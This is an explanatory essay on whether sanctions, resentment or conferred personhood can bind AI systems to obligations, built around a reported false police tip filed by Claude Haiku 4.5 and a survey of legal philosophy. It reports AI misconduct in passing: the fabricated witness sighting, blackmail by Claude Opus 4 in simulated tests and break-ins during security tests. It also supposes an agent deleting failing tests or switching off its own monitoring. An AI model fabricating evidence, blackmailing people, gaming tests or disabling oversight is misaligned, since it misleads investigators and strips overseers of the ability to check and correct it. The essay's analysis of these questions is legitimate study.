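# Whether sanctions and resentment can place AI systems under genuine obligations

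## What it means for a norm to bind an AI system

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system breaks a rule, people often respond much as they would to a person. They correct it, retrain it, take it out of service or complain about it, and some resent it. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that these responses can make a rule binding on the system itself, so that it ought to comply. Others hold that the responses only change or describe the system's behaviour. This disagreement extends an older one about whether rules bind anyone because of the threat of a penalty, the acceptance of a community, the agent's own commitments, or something that holds regardless of how people respond.

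### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the Philadelphia police use to gather information about unsolved killings. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reported that the model was working through a test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. It filled in the page's tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time of the murder. It had seen nobody, and the page gave no description. The model asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant but left the name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).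 Anthropic's instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything that could do damage, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the episode on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (Anthropic says 8 October). It published the episode on 9 October, along with other cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

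The police criticized the company and demanded nothing of Claude. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. But one version of the headline on TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* shifted the blame to Claude by reporting that the police had called the "rogue behavior" unacceptable, when they had used the word about the delay.

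Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It took some tests offline and stopped others, built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases when it tried them, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems. It also said that it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Of these measures, only the change in training acts on the model rather than its surroundings, and Anthropic conceded that this kind of training is not yet enough by itself.

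Anthropic thought Claude had probably just been producing sample content for its task and hadn't meant the tip to mislead anyone, though it said its view might change. Lying requires an intent to deceive, so if Anthropic is right, the tip was false but not a lie. A critic could still accuse the model of carelessness if there was something it was obliged to be careful about.

### Models, instances and agents

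To ask whether Claude was bound by anything, we first need to know what "Claude" refers to. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which are set by a training procedure in stages rather than written by hand. In the first stage, the procedure gives the model a passage of text with the continuation hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers to make the real continuation slightly more probable. After many such adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including a witness's message to the police. It picks up unwanted patterns in the same way. Gulf News reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic has traced an earlier model's attempts at blackmail, in tests, to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

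Developers then train the model further on feedback. In one method, people write or select good answers, and the procedure makes similar answers more probable. In another, which uses reward, the model answers a request, a human rater or another program scores the answers, and the procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. "Reward" and "penalty" here are names for quantities in a calculation. Whether any of this amounts to punishment is disputed, but it does change behaviour. In one set of simulated office scenarios, Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, turned to blackmail and similar misconduct as often as 96% of the time, The Jerusalem Post reported. After changes in training, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the tip to Philadelphia, had a perfect score on the same kind of test.

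When training ends, the developer fixes the model's numerical weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Many copies of the model can then run at once. Each run, called an instance, has its own instructions and record of what has happened so far, and usually keeps nothing once it stops. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser and often some form of memory. Developers rely on these distinctions when they report incidents. In its September 2026 assessment of break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic noted that each involved a single Claude instance, which never tried to coordinate with other agents.

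Somebody who blames "Claude" for the tip might therefore mean the instance that wrote it, the model that thousands of other instances share, or the whole arrangement of model, browser and instructions. The choice matters because the instance had presumably stopped running long before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, so no later response could affect it. Retraining affects future instances, none of which filed the July tip.

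### Three claims about the case

There are three things one might assert about Claude and false tips, and people slide easily from one to another:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually files no false tips.
2. Anthropic wants it to file none.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 ought not to file them.

The claim about what Claude usually does describes a regularity. One tests it by counting cases, and a false tip is then an exception to the pattern, not a violation. The claim about what Anthropic wants introduces a norm, a standard by which conduct can be judged correct or incorrect, and by that standard the tip was a failure. But people hold many things to standards without supposing that those things have duties. If a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire, it has failed, and its manufacturer or the landlord may be at fault, but the alarm itself has not wronged anyone.

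Only the claim that Claude ought not to file false tips states an obligation for Claude. An obligation is a requirement that applies to an agent whether or not it wants to comply, and breaching it without an excuse is open to criticism. A norm binds a system if the system ought to comply with it, and merely describes the system if it only summarises or predicts what the system does. An entity to which obligations can apply is a normative subject. An adult human being is one, a smoke alarm is not, and whether Claude is one remains an open question.

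These claims are easy to confuse because English uses "should" for all of them. We say that a train should be here by now, that an alarm should have gone off, and that someone should not have lied. Anthropic listed the tip among cases of Claude submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have". The same phrase could describe a defective product or a child who misbehaved, so it doesn't show which kind of claim Anthropic was making.

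Anthropic's explicit instructions did not forbid submitting forms, so they do not settle which sense applies. If Claude were obliged only to do what its makers had told it, it would have breached no obligation. Yet Anthropic counted the tip as something that should not have happened. Anthropic may have wanted more from Claude than it had put in the instructions, or the standard may have come from elsewhere, such as the ordinary rule against inventing evidence, which nobody at Anthropic had to write down.

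What makers want can also conflict with what a system ought to do. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm. A fictional version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence, dismissed the concern and told Claude to stop, but Claude kept raising it. Anthropic's researchers invented the scenario, and it gives no evidence that Claude has obligations. But a reader who thinks Claude did right is applying some standard other than the chief executive's order. A defender of the makers' authority can reply that Anthropic had trained Claude to "do the right thing", so Claude was following the company's deeper wish over a passing one. On this view Claude still did what its makers wanted, but only because they wanted it to follow a standard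 beyond their own orders.

Companies' obligations are distinct from any obligations of AI systems themselves. ABC News, in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), mentioned an agreement that technology leaders, including Amodei, had signed in September to police themselves, and which President Trump described as "morally binding". If the agreement binds anyone, it binds those who signed it. Similarly, a dog's owner may have a duty to keep the dog from biting, but this does not imply that the dog has duties.

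People slide more easily from describing language models to ascribing obligations to them than they do with dogs or smoke alarms, because language models can give reasons for what they do. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a short forum post, points out that until recently anything able to give reasons could also answer for its actions, so nobody had cause to check whether the two abilities were separate. People could therefore recognise a responsible party by its ability to give reasons, which language models now share. The post argues that saying a model "wants" to get round a filter may predict its behaviour well, but that this is no evidence that there is someone there to be held responsible. One reply goes further, claiming that a language model cannot make amends or pay a penalty, and has no continuing existence as a coherent thing. Another compares such talk to speaking of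 a table's legs, which is useful so long as nobody expects the table to walk. Neither reply proves that models have no obligations, but both put the burden of proof on anyone who would infer obligations from fluent speech alone.

### Legal, conversational, social and moral obligations

If the tip breached an obligation, it matters which kind. Legal obligations come from a legal system's rules, and lawmakers decide whom those rules apply to. Laws against false reports to the police apply to persons. A company can be a legal person because lawmakers have given it that status, which Claude does not currently have.

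The tip was also, or appeared to be, an attempt to tell somebody something. A speaker who says "I recall seeing someone" normally vouches for having seen someone, and the listener may ask for details. Conversation carries obligations of this sort, to say what one believes and to have grounds for it. They rule out even lies that are legal, as most are. Whether they bound Claude depends on whether producing the words is enough to count as vouching for their truth.

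Social obligations rest on what a group accepts and expects of those with a role in it, such as colleagues, guests or witnesses. The police complained that Claude had presented what it had made up "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". On that description, part of the offence was that Claude acted as a witness without being entitled to. But if only people can be witnesses, the duties of a witness may not have applied to Claude at all, and the complaint should be directed at whoever gave it access to the form.

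Moral obligations are supposed to hold regardless of law or local custom. Here the people with a claim would be the victim's family, the investigators whose time a false lead would waste, and any passer-by who happened to fit the invented sighting. Their interests were at stake whoever wrote the message. This gives someone a strong reason to prevent such messages, but it does not yet make Claude the one who owed those people that protection.

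The answer could well differ between kinds of obligation. Lawmakers might give AI systems legal duties, as they have given them to companies, without settling whether those systems have moral duties. An argument about one kind of obligation therefore needs a further step before it applies to another.

### How a response could bear on an obligation

A sanction is an unwelcome consequence imposed on an agent because it broke a norm. A power cut that stops an AI agent halfway through a task is not a sanction, because nobody imposed it for a breach. Nor is a consequence that is in no way unwelcome to the agent. Resentment is a feeling and need not have any consequence for its target. The philosopher P. F. Strawson grouped it with indignation and guilt as reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show in their conduct. People resent injuries to themselves, are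 indignant at injuries to others, and feel guilty about injuries they have done to others.

If the tip had got through, a detective could have spent a week on it, learned where it came from, and resented Claude. Anthropic could then have retrained the model in response. How might the detective's resentment, or the retraining, relate to an obligation not to file false tips?

The rule might bind Claude because those who break it face a hostile response. On this view, without such responses the rule would exist only on paper. The dates in the real case are a problem for a crude version of this view. Nobody outside the test knew about the tip for ten weeks after 18 July, and a response in October can hardly have made the tip a breach in July. A defender would do better to say that the standing practice of responding creates the obligation, so that Claude was already liable to a sanction when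 it pressed the button, whether or not one ever came.

Resentment might instead be fitting only because the obligation already exists. An attitude is fitting when it represents its object accurately. Fear represents its object as dangerous, so fearing a harmless spider is a mistake, even if the fear is useful. If resentment represents Claude as having failed to meet an obligation, then the detective's resentment is fitting only if Claude already had that obligation. The resentment cannot also create the obligation, because it would then have to make itself fitting. Anyone who wants to derive the obligation from resentment must either avoid this circularity or treat widespread resentment only as evidence of an obligation with some other source.

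Enforcement only makes compliance more likely with an obligation that comes from elsewhere, as a fine does for drivers who were already bound to stop at a red light. Its success doesn't show whether there was an obligation, since a fence keeps cattle off the road even though they have no duty to stay off it. If the retrained model never files another false tip, that is equally consistent with Claude having had an obligation all along and with its having had none.

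The remaining possibility is that a response helps to form an agent capable of having the obligation. Parents scold a two-year-old for hitting before the child can grasp why hitting is wrong, and the scolding helps the child come to grasp it. Philosophers call this kind of blame proleptic because it treats its target as already able to respond to certain reasons, and may thereby help the target become able to. On this view, the July tip in Philadelphia would still have breached no obligation. The detective's anger and Anthropic's retraining could contribute only to what some later model might owe, and only if they left that model able to see the grief of a victim's family as a reason not to invent a sighting. Making the model less likely to invent one would not be enough.

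## The view that sanctions create obligations

The strongest version of the view that sanctions create obligations holds that having an obligation is the same thing as being exposed to a penalty. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, took this view of legal duty in 1776. John Underwood Lewis, in *Obligation and the Law* (1971), quotes Bentham's formula that my duty is whatever I am "liable to be punished according to law" for not doing. Bentham thought that nobody could form the idea of a duty without the idea of punishment, by which he meant pain attached to an act. He also recognized moral and religious duties, each with its own punisher. Officials punish breaches of legal duty, God punishes breaches of religious duty, and the community punishes breaches of moral duty through its ill will and the various ways people make it felt.

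For Bentham, then, public resentment could itself create a moral duty, provided that it hurt the person resented. He thought that anyone who called something a duty but could point to none of these punishers was only reporting displeasure, and should say so. He would give the same reply to anyone who insists that, whatever people might do about it, Claude ought not to have invented a sighting.

### From Austin to Mill

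The English jurist John Austin defined duty in terms of sanctions in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). On his account, you command me if you express a wish that I do something and are able and willing to harm me if I don't. Because I am liable to that harm, I have a duty to obey, and the harm is the sanction. "Command", "duty" and "sanction" are three names for the same situation, each emphasizing a different part of it.

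Whether an instruction is a command depends on whether the speaker can and will harm those who refuse, not on its tone. "Please do not submit forms" could therefore impose a duty on an AI agent, while a prohibition in capital letters that nobody meant to enforce could not.

The harm need not be great or likely. The theologian William Paley seemed to hold that an obligation requires a "violent" motive. Austin replied that no motive makes obedience certain, and that "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil" is enough for a duty. He said that a worse or more probable evil makes the obligation stronger, but he meant only that it makes the person more likely to obey.

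Austin also refused to count rewards as sanctions. If I offer to pay you for a service, you have no duty to perform it, but if you do, you gain a right to the money and I have a duty to pay you. Rewards and sanctions are hard to distinguish in AI training. A developer can give 10 points to an answer that follows a rule and 0 to one that breaks it, or can give 0 and minus 10. The gap is the same, and a training procedure that responds only to the gap will produce the same behaviour. On Austin's definition, the minus 10 might impose a duty and the plus 10 could not, even though the resulting models could be identical.

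In *Utilitarianism* (1863, chapter 5), John Stuart Mill also linked duty to punishment, but to whether a person ought to be punished. He wrote that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person "ought to be punished in some way or other for doing it", whether by the law, other people's opinion or their own conscience. For Mill, duty is something that others may exact from a person "as one exacts a debt". We may want people to do other things, and even despise them for not doing them, but we would only urge them to do these things.

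Mill therefore asked whether a person deserves a penalty, whereas Austin asked whether one might actually follow. Mill added that there can be good reasons not to enforce a duty, but that the person who owed it would still have no grounds to complain if someone did. An act can therefore be wrong even if nobody punishes it. In the Philadelphia case, the ten weeks in which nobody outside the test knew about the false tip would not affect whether Claude did wrong in July.

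### Why the theory suits AI systems

Many accounts of obligation require consciousness, free will, a conscience or something else that AI systems are not agreed to have. The sanction theory, in its plain Austinian form, requires only an agent whose conduct penalties can influence. The agent must recognise what somebody wants, foresee that doing otherwise may lead to something it avoids, and adjust its behaviour. Researchers can test each of these abilities by raising the penalty, or the chance of it, and observing whether the agent changes course. A company feels nothing, but the prospect of a fine still changes what it does. If that is enough for the company to have a duty, it is hard to see why a capable AI agent would need an inner life to have one.

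The theory also gives a reply to the objection that a model cannot owe anything because its makers gave it its dispositions. Mill discussed the same objection about human beings, which the social reformer Robert Owen had raised by arguing that all punishment is unjust because education and circumstances make criminals' characters. Mill thought people had invented the idea of free will to escape this argument, believing they could not justify punishing someone for a hateful will unless that will was uncaused. If Mill was right that punishment can be justified without an uncaused will, Anthropic's part in shaping Claude does not by itself prevent Claude from having obligations.

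Austin required both the party who commands and the party who obeys to be rational. He dismissed talk of "laws" for animals as a metaphor, because an animal's intelligence is "too bounded to conceive the purpose of a law". A language model can restate a rule, explain its purpose and predict what happens to those who break it, so it has a much better claim than an animal to meet this condition.

Austin also wrote that something a party does not fear is not an evil in prospect for that party. To apply the theory to AI systems, a defender has to read "fear" as no more than a settled tendency to avoid something. A critic will object that a system's tendency to keep a number low does not make a high number bad for it.

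### A shortcut worth 10

An operator might tell an AI agent to make a program pass its tests but forbid it to delete any test that fails. Deleting one would save the agent work worth 10 on whatever scale governs its choices. If the operator detects the deletion, the agent loses 50 but keeps the 10. If the chance of detection is *p*, deleting the test is worth 10 − 50*p* on average.

| Chance of detection | Average value of the shortcut | Where the incentive points | Duty not to delete, for Austin | Duty not to delete, for Mill |
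|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 − 5 = +5 | Delete the test | Yes | Yes, if deletion deserves punishment |
| 30% | 10 − 15 = −5 | Leave it alone | Yes, and stronger | Yes, if deletion deserves punishment |
| 0% | 10 − 0 = +10 | Delete the test | No | Yes, if deletion deserves punishment |

The shortcut stops benefiting the agent once the chance of detection reaches 20%, but the Austinian duty is the same on either side of that threshold. An agent that deletes the test when the chance of detection is 10% serves its own interest and still breaches its duty. It is therefore unfair to accuse Austin of confusing duty with self-interest, since his account allows for duties that an agent would gain by breaking.

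This view runs into trouble when the chance of a penalty is zero. If the operator switches off the monitoring and the agent faces no other penalty, the duty lapses even though the agent's instructions still prohibit the deletion. An agent that could switch off the monitoring itself could release itself from its duty, unless it risked a penalty for doing so. For Mill, the chance of detection is irrelevant because it does not affect what the deletion deserves.

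### Hart's gunman

In "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart made the objections to this view that most philosophers of law came to regard as decisive. In his example, a gunman orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. We would say that the victim was obliged to hand it over, but not that he had an obligation or duty to do so.

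Being obliged to do something differs from having an obligation to do it. Saying that the victim was obliged to pay mainly describes his psychology: he believed that he would suffer if he refused, and he paid to avoid it. It normally implies that he did pay. A man called up for military service, by contrast, has an obligation to report whether or not he does, and even if he is sure that nobody will find out. Lewis similarly separates motives and prudent reasons from obligations. Escaping a sanction can be someone's own motive for obeying a law, or a prudent reason that anyone might have, but neither explains why people ought to obey.

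The gunman example can easily be adapted to the AI agent. Suppose an intruder breaks into the operator's account and threatens to take 50 from the agent unless it sends out customers' private records. The intruder has expressed a wish and is able and willing to impose the loss. The agent's calculation has the same form as before, and by Austin's definition it now has a duty to leak the records. Austin could say that this would not be a *legal* duty, because strictly legal duties come from a political superior. Hart answered that even if the gunman were sovereign and his orders were general and habitually obeyed, this would only be the original situation on a larger scale.

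Hart also considered cases where there is no chance of detection. It makes sense to say that a man had an obligation to report for service even though he had fled the country or bribed the court and stood "not the slightest chance" of punishment. If having an obligation meant being likely to suffer for disobedience, that statement would contradict itself. The agent that disables its own monitoring is like the man who bribes the court, and few people would think that doing so released either from their obligations.

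Hart's deepest objection is that a theory built only from wishes, harms and probabilities leaves out what a breach means to people who accept a rule. Someone who watches a busy junction for long enough can predict that cars will stop when the light turns red. The drivers take the red light as a signal that gives them a reason to stop. When somebody drives through it, they treat this as "a reason for hostility", while the watcher sees only a sign that hostility will follow. Hart called the drivers' position the internal point of view and the watcher's the external one. An agent that only computes 10 − 50*p* treats the prohibition as the watcher treats the light. An operator who complains that the agent *violated* the rule speaks from the internal point of view, so the theory leaves that complaint out.

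The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* raises the related objection that the law does not treat murdering and going to prison as just as acceptable as never murdering. An English judgment of 1984 made the point by holding that nobody can buy permission to break the law, whether the price is called a penalty or a fee. If the loss of 50 were a fee, an agent that deleted the test and paid would owe nothing more, but if the same loss were a fine, the agent would still have done what it ought not to have done.

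Hart kept a role for social pressure in his own account. He thought that people regard a rule as imposing an obligation when they insist on conformity and press hard on those who deviate, and that talk of obligation would have little point in a legal system where sanctions generally failed. But the person under pressure need not feel it. A hardened swindler who leaves without paying the rent had an obligation to pay, even if he felt no compulsion. So on Hart's view, feeling nothing would not exempt an AI system. The obligation depends mainly on a group accepting the rule and using it as a standard, and this acceptance largely replaces the penalty that Austin relied on.

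### Kelsen and Schauer

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen kept sanctions at the centre of law without reducing duty to a prediction of punishment. He thought that a legal system containing the norm "He who murders ought to be punished" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) did not also need "You shall not murder". For Kelsen, the "ought" strictly applies to the coercive act, which the law commands or authorises officials to carry out. The citizen's duty to avoid whatever would trigger that act follows indirectly. Vinx (2013), in *Austin, Kelsen, and the model of sovereignty*, argues that Kelsen's attack on Austin anticipated the key elements of Hart's.

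Kelsen's version handles both awkward cases. Officials still ought to punish an offence that has no chance of being detected, and no valid norm authorises the gunman to shoot people who keep their money.

This view also makes legal duties for AI systems look very easy to create. If a statute directed officials to take out of service any model that files a false police report, Claude would seem to have a legal duty not to file one, whatever Claude is like. But a statute that directs officials to destroy any dog that bites has the same form, and hardly anyone would conclude that dogs have a legal duty not to bite. A follower of Kelsen needs some way to distinguish a sanction against a wrongdoer from a safety measure against a hazard. The form of the norm does not provide one, because officials are the only people to whom either statute clearly addresses an "ought".

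Frederick Schauer, in *Was Austin Right after All?* (2010), defended Austin more directly. Connie Rosati, reviewing the article for Jotwell (2010), sets out two arguments. The first is that people, including judges in their opinions, do not separate "obliged" from "has an obligation" nearly as sharply as Hart suggested, so his contrast from ordinary language is too weak to refute a whole theory. The second is that the importance of sanctions depends on what a theory of law is for. One imaginable legal system without sanctions is enough to show that they are inessential if the theory's task is to find what every possible legal system must have. But a theory meant to explain law as people actually live under it misses something large if it pushes coercion to the margins. According to The New Rambler's *Coercion and the Law*, Schauer compared coercion in law to flight in birds. Some birds cannot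 fly, but an account of birds that ignored flight would be poor.

Hart was closer to this view than his reputation suggests. Another Jotwell review of Schauer's work quotes Hart as denying that every law must have a sanction but finding it at least plausible that a legal system must provide for some. *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign* (2016) goes further than Schauer and defends coercion as part of the definition of law. *Between Stick and Carrot* (2025), by contrast, uses the difference between threatened punishment and promised reward to argue that conceptual analysis still has a role alongside the empirical study of law.

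Schauer conceded a good deal, including that Austin neglected rules that give people powers, such as the power to make a will, and that his picture of the sovereign was too simple. The claim that survives, as Rosati puts it, is that sanctions may be essential to legal duty even if they are not essential to duty in general. That position is respectable and would matter a great deal to anyone drafting duties for AI systems, but it does not help show that the prospect of retraining put Claude under a moral obligation to the detectives in Philadelphia.

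### What makes a sanction correct

In the example of the failing test, the operator takes 50 from the agent for deleting the test. On another day, a vandal with access to the system takes 50 from the agent for leaving a test in place. We want to say that the operator imposed a sanction and the vandal merely used force. The obvious reason is that there was a norm against deleting tests and the operator was right to enforce it.

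If only sanctions make norms, then the norm that makes the operator's penalty correct must itself rest on a sanction. That sanction might be the operator's employer disciplining staff who penalise agents for the wrong things. But a malicious employer could discipline staff for penalising agents for the right things, so we need a reason to call the first employer's discipline correct, and that requires another norm with another sanction behind it. The same problem arises at every level, so the explanation always assumes the correctness it is meant to explain.

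The chain of sanctions might go on for ever, which explains nothing. It might form a circle, with the members of a group sanctioning one another's sanctions, as in some modern theories that treat norms as patterns of sanctioning. Or it might stop at power, as it does for Bentham and Austin. Bentham argued that a supreme governing body can have no legal duties, since anyone who could lawfully punish it would be supreme in its place. This is consistent, and neither man would have objected to it, because both wanted to describe duty as a plain fact about who will hurt whom. But it means that the operator differs from the vandal only in being stronger or punishing more regularly. We can then predict what will happen to an agent that deletes tests, but there is no sense in which it *ought* to leave them alone. Samuel Pufendorf had seen the difficulty in the seventeenth century, when he required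 a superior to have just reasons for demanding obedience as well as the strength to punish.

Himma (2011), in *Towards a Comprehensive Positivist Theory of Legal Obligation*, offers the most careful attempt to ground legal obligation partly in sanctions. He considers an objection, which he credits to the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, that coercion cannot be what an obligation consists of because the breach of the obligation justifies the coercion. Himma answers by distinguishing the *authorisation* of coercion from its *application*. The law authorises officials in advance to use force against people who break a certain rule. This authorisation is part of what makes the rule binding, and the binding rule then justifies the use of force in a particular case, so the account is not circular. The rule can bind even if the chance of detection is zero, since officials can have authority that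 they never get the opportunity to use.

That removes the circularity but leaves open who gave the officials their authority. Himma follows Hart in answering that officials accept shared rules for identifying what counts as law and treat those rules as standards for their own conduct. The regress ends with this acceptance. Sanctions still help explain why citizens are bound, but they can do so only if some people already follow rules for another reason.

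### Deserved punishment

Mill's account easily avoids the gunman problem because it ties duty to deserved punishment. A man who refuses to hand over his money doesn't deserve punishment, so he had no duty to hand it over, however likely the gunman was to fire. The same is true of the agent that refuses to leak private records. The medieval English jurist Bracton, whom Lewis cites alongside Bentham's formula, similarly says that people are disgraced by the reason they deserved the rod, not by the blow itself.

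But if a person deserves to be punished for an act, the natural explanation is that the act was wrong. If so, deserved punishment cannot create that wrongness, and the account is circular in the same way as one based on fitting resentment. Mill's own description of moral resentment is open to this objection. He wrote that a person whose resentment is really a moral feeling considers whether an act is blameable before allowing himself to resent it. That person must be applying some test of blame, and if the test is whether the act was wrong, his resentment presupposes the wrongness it was supposed to explain.

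Asked why society ought to protect a person's rights, Mill said he could give no reason except general utility, meaning the general happiness. He could say the same about punishment, so that an act is wrong when punishing it would be useful. This definition avoids the circularity but is too broad. It may be useful to retrain a model that made an innocent mistake, or to delete a popular model in public to frighten careless developers, but neither fact would show that the model had done wrong. A follower of Mill can reply that such a model is not among what Mill called the "proper objects of punishment". But the follower then needs to say what makes something a proper object, and that is hard to do without first deciding what could reasonably be demanded of it.

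A better reading applies the test of utility to rules. The rule against inventing evidence protects people's security, which Mill considered the most vital of all interests. The rule is therefore worth enforcing, and breaking it is wrong. This reading avoids the circle without counting the innocent mistake as wrong. It also changes the theory, because the obligation now comes from the value of the rule. Liability to punishment only distinguishes what we may demand of people from what it would merely be good of them to do.

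On that reading, the case of the false tip depends on whether it is worth enforcing the rule against language models themselves as well as against the companies that run them. If holding Anthropic alone responsible for every form its models submit would protect detectives from false leads just as well, then there is no utilitarian reason to count Claude among those the rule binds.

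## The view that communities and legislatures can confer obligations on AI

People can hold Anthropic responsible for what Claude submits because Anthropic has an address, assets and executives. Some AI agents may have no such company or person behind them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then does some harm, a court will find no person to hold responsible. The researchers think a community could deal with such a case by making the AI itself answerable.

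Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a status that exists because a community or legal system confers it, like being an owner or a company. It consists of a bundle of obligations, both those the entity owes others (its responsibilities) and those others owe it (its rights). Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom had shown that communities divide up property in a similar way, so that a farmer can be entitled to work a field but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues want to divide personhood too. An AI agent could be open to sanctions without having a vote, and it could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. One bundle they sketch includes an AI's rights to own property, make contracts and go on existing, and its duties to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. In a temporary version, the AI would lose the right to go on existing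 and gain a duty to delete itself under specified conditions.

The bundle also needs an address, so that people know whom to deal with when something goes wrong. People have bodies and names, companies have registered offices, and an AI agent could have an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity. For this reason the proposal covers long-running agents with a memory, but not the models that power them. The instance of Claude that wrote to the Philadelphia police would have been a poor candidate. Even with long-running agents, it can be hard to say which entity a penalty would reach, because they can copy themselves, split and merge, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

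### Norms as patterns of approval

The proposal rests on a theory of norms that Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues set out a year earlier in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The theory starts from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. English speakers say "hello" when they pick up the phone because other English speakers do, and another word would work just as well if everyone switched to it.

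A sanction, in this theory, is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval. The term is much broader than a penalty for a breach, since it includes praise and a sanction need not affect its target. If you complain to a friend about a stranger who pushed into a queue, the stranger may never find out, but your friend learns that you disapprove of pushing in. When strangers across most of a society conventionally approve of some behaviour, or disapprove of the alternative, that behaviour is normative.

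The researchers model people as if they had a language model in their heads, which produces behaviour by continuing a text made up of memories and current circumstances. They can then define sensitivity to sanctions without mentioning reward or pain. In simplified form, an actor is sensitive to a sanction if

p(*a* | *o*, *m*′) < p(*a* | *o*, *m*),

where *a* is an act, *o* is what the actor observes, *m* is its memory, and *m*′ is the same memory with somebody's disapproval added after an earlier instance of the act. The inequality means that remembering the disapproval makes the act less likely. A real language model could easily satisfy this definition. One could put into its context a report that people had condemned somebody for inventing a witness sighting, and check whether the model became less likely to invent one.

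Leibo and colleagues define obligation in terms of these sanctions: "People are obliged to follow a norm, or otherwise they will be sanctioned". This definition resembles Austin's, but it withstands two of Hart's objections to Austin. Under it, a gunman creates no obligation to hand over money, because society at large does not disapprove of people who refuse. A man who flees the country to avoid military service is still obliged to serve, because people at home still condemn men like him, whether or not he hears about it.

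A bad practice that everybody takes part in is a harder case for the theory. If a whole society shunned shopkeepers who refused to pay protection money, the theory implies that shopkeepers would have an obligation to pay it. Most people would instead say that the shopkeepers were being wrongly pressured to pay.

The 2024 theory draws on a study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd of what provokes disapproval among the Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya who go on cattle raids together. Mathew and Boyd told participants about a warrior who had contributed nothing to a fight, and asked whether they would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or refuse to let him marry their daughter. Participants endorsed these sanctions significantly more often if he was a coward than if he was unskilled. Leibo and colleagues take this to show that people sanction the breach of a norm, and not just a poor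 performance. But a critic can argue from the same result that the participants seem to have judged first that the coward had done wrong, and to have wanted to punish him for that reason. If so, the sanction followed the judgment and cannot be what made it correct.

### Moral talk as a sanction

The reply depends on the 2024 theory's account of moral talk, which treats it as a kind of sanctioning. Someone who calls an act moral asserts that the community approves of it and disapproves of its opposite, and this pushes listeners towards the act. Calling a norm moral also asserts that it is important enough to override other norms and that it applies very widely. So on this theory, a columnist who wrote that Claude was morally obliged not to invent evidence would be adding to the disapproval from which the norm arises, rather than reporting a fact that existed apart from anybody's reactions.

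On this view, public resentment of AI systems directly helps create obligations once people voice it. The view also makes it hard to explain how a whole community can be wrong. Suppose a woman in a city where nearly everyone accepts slavery says that slavery is immoral. If she is reporting what her community disapproves of, she is mistaken. If she is trying to change what it disapproves of, she isn't mistaken, but her neighbours can ask why they should go along with her, and answering "because it is wrong" would only repeat her attempt to change their attitudes.

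Leibo and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They think philosophers who claim to have discovered a moral truth are proposing to change a norm. People can still criticise a norm, they argue, by judging it by its consequences or by the standards of another norm. But they also adopt the principle that "any theory that declares most people to be irrational or immoral is untenable". That principle fits badly with their own history of personhood, in which they mention that Aristotle excluded women and slaves from the moral and political life of the city. If most of his fellow citizens agreed with him, the principle would also rule out any theory that called them immoral. Anyone who thinks the slaves were wronged before there was any movement to free them needs a source of obligation other than the community's approval.

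The 2024 theory was more cautious and left open whether some moral truths hold for every culture. A defender could therefore accept its account of how norms spread without accepting that an obligation is only a pattern of approval.

### The ship in the dock

Leibo and colleagues take their favourite example from maritime law. If a ship smashes into a harbour wall, the harbour authority could sue the owner, but the owner may live abroad or be hiding behind shell companies. The authority can instead bring an action *in rem*, which means against a thing. Officials arrest the ship, and it becomes the defendant, though nobody involved has to believe that it has a mind. The owner can come to court, contest the claim and pay whatever is due. If nobody appears and satisfies the claim, the court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo and pay the harbour authority out of the proceeds.

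It is hard to see what duty the ship could have breached. A duty not to hit harbour walls would have to guide whoever was steering, and the ship was not steering itself. Nor does the sale leave the ship any worse off, since the loss falls on its owner. Calling the ship liable is a convenient way to say that its owner could lose it, and that risk gives owners a reason to hire careful crews and appear in court. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues accordingly say in *Law-Following AI* that such proceedings "really concern" the legal relations between human beings and the thing.

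A pragmatist can answer that nobody should want more than this from the word "liable", because the arrangement pays for the wall. If so, a thing can be "liable" even though it could never have complied with anything.

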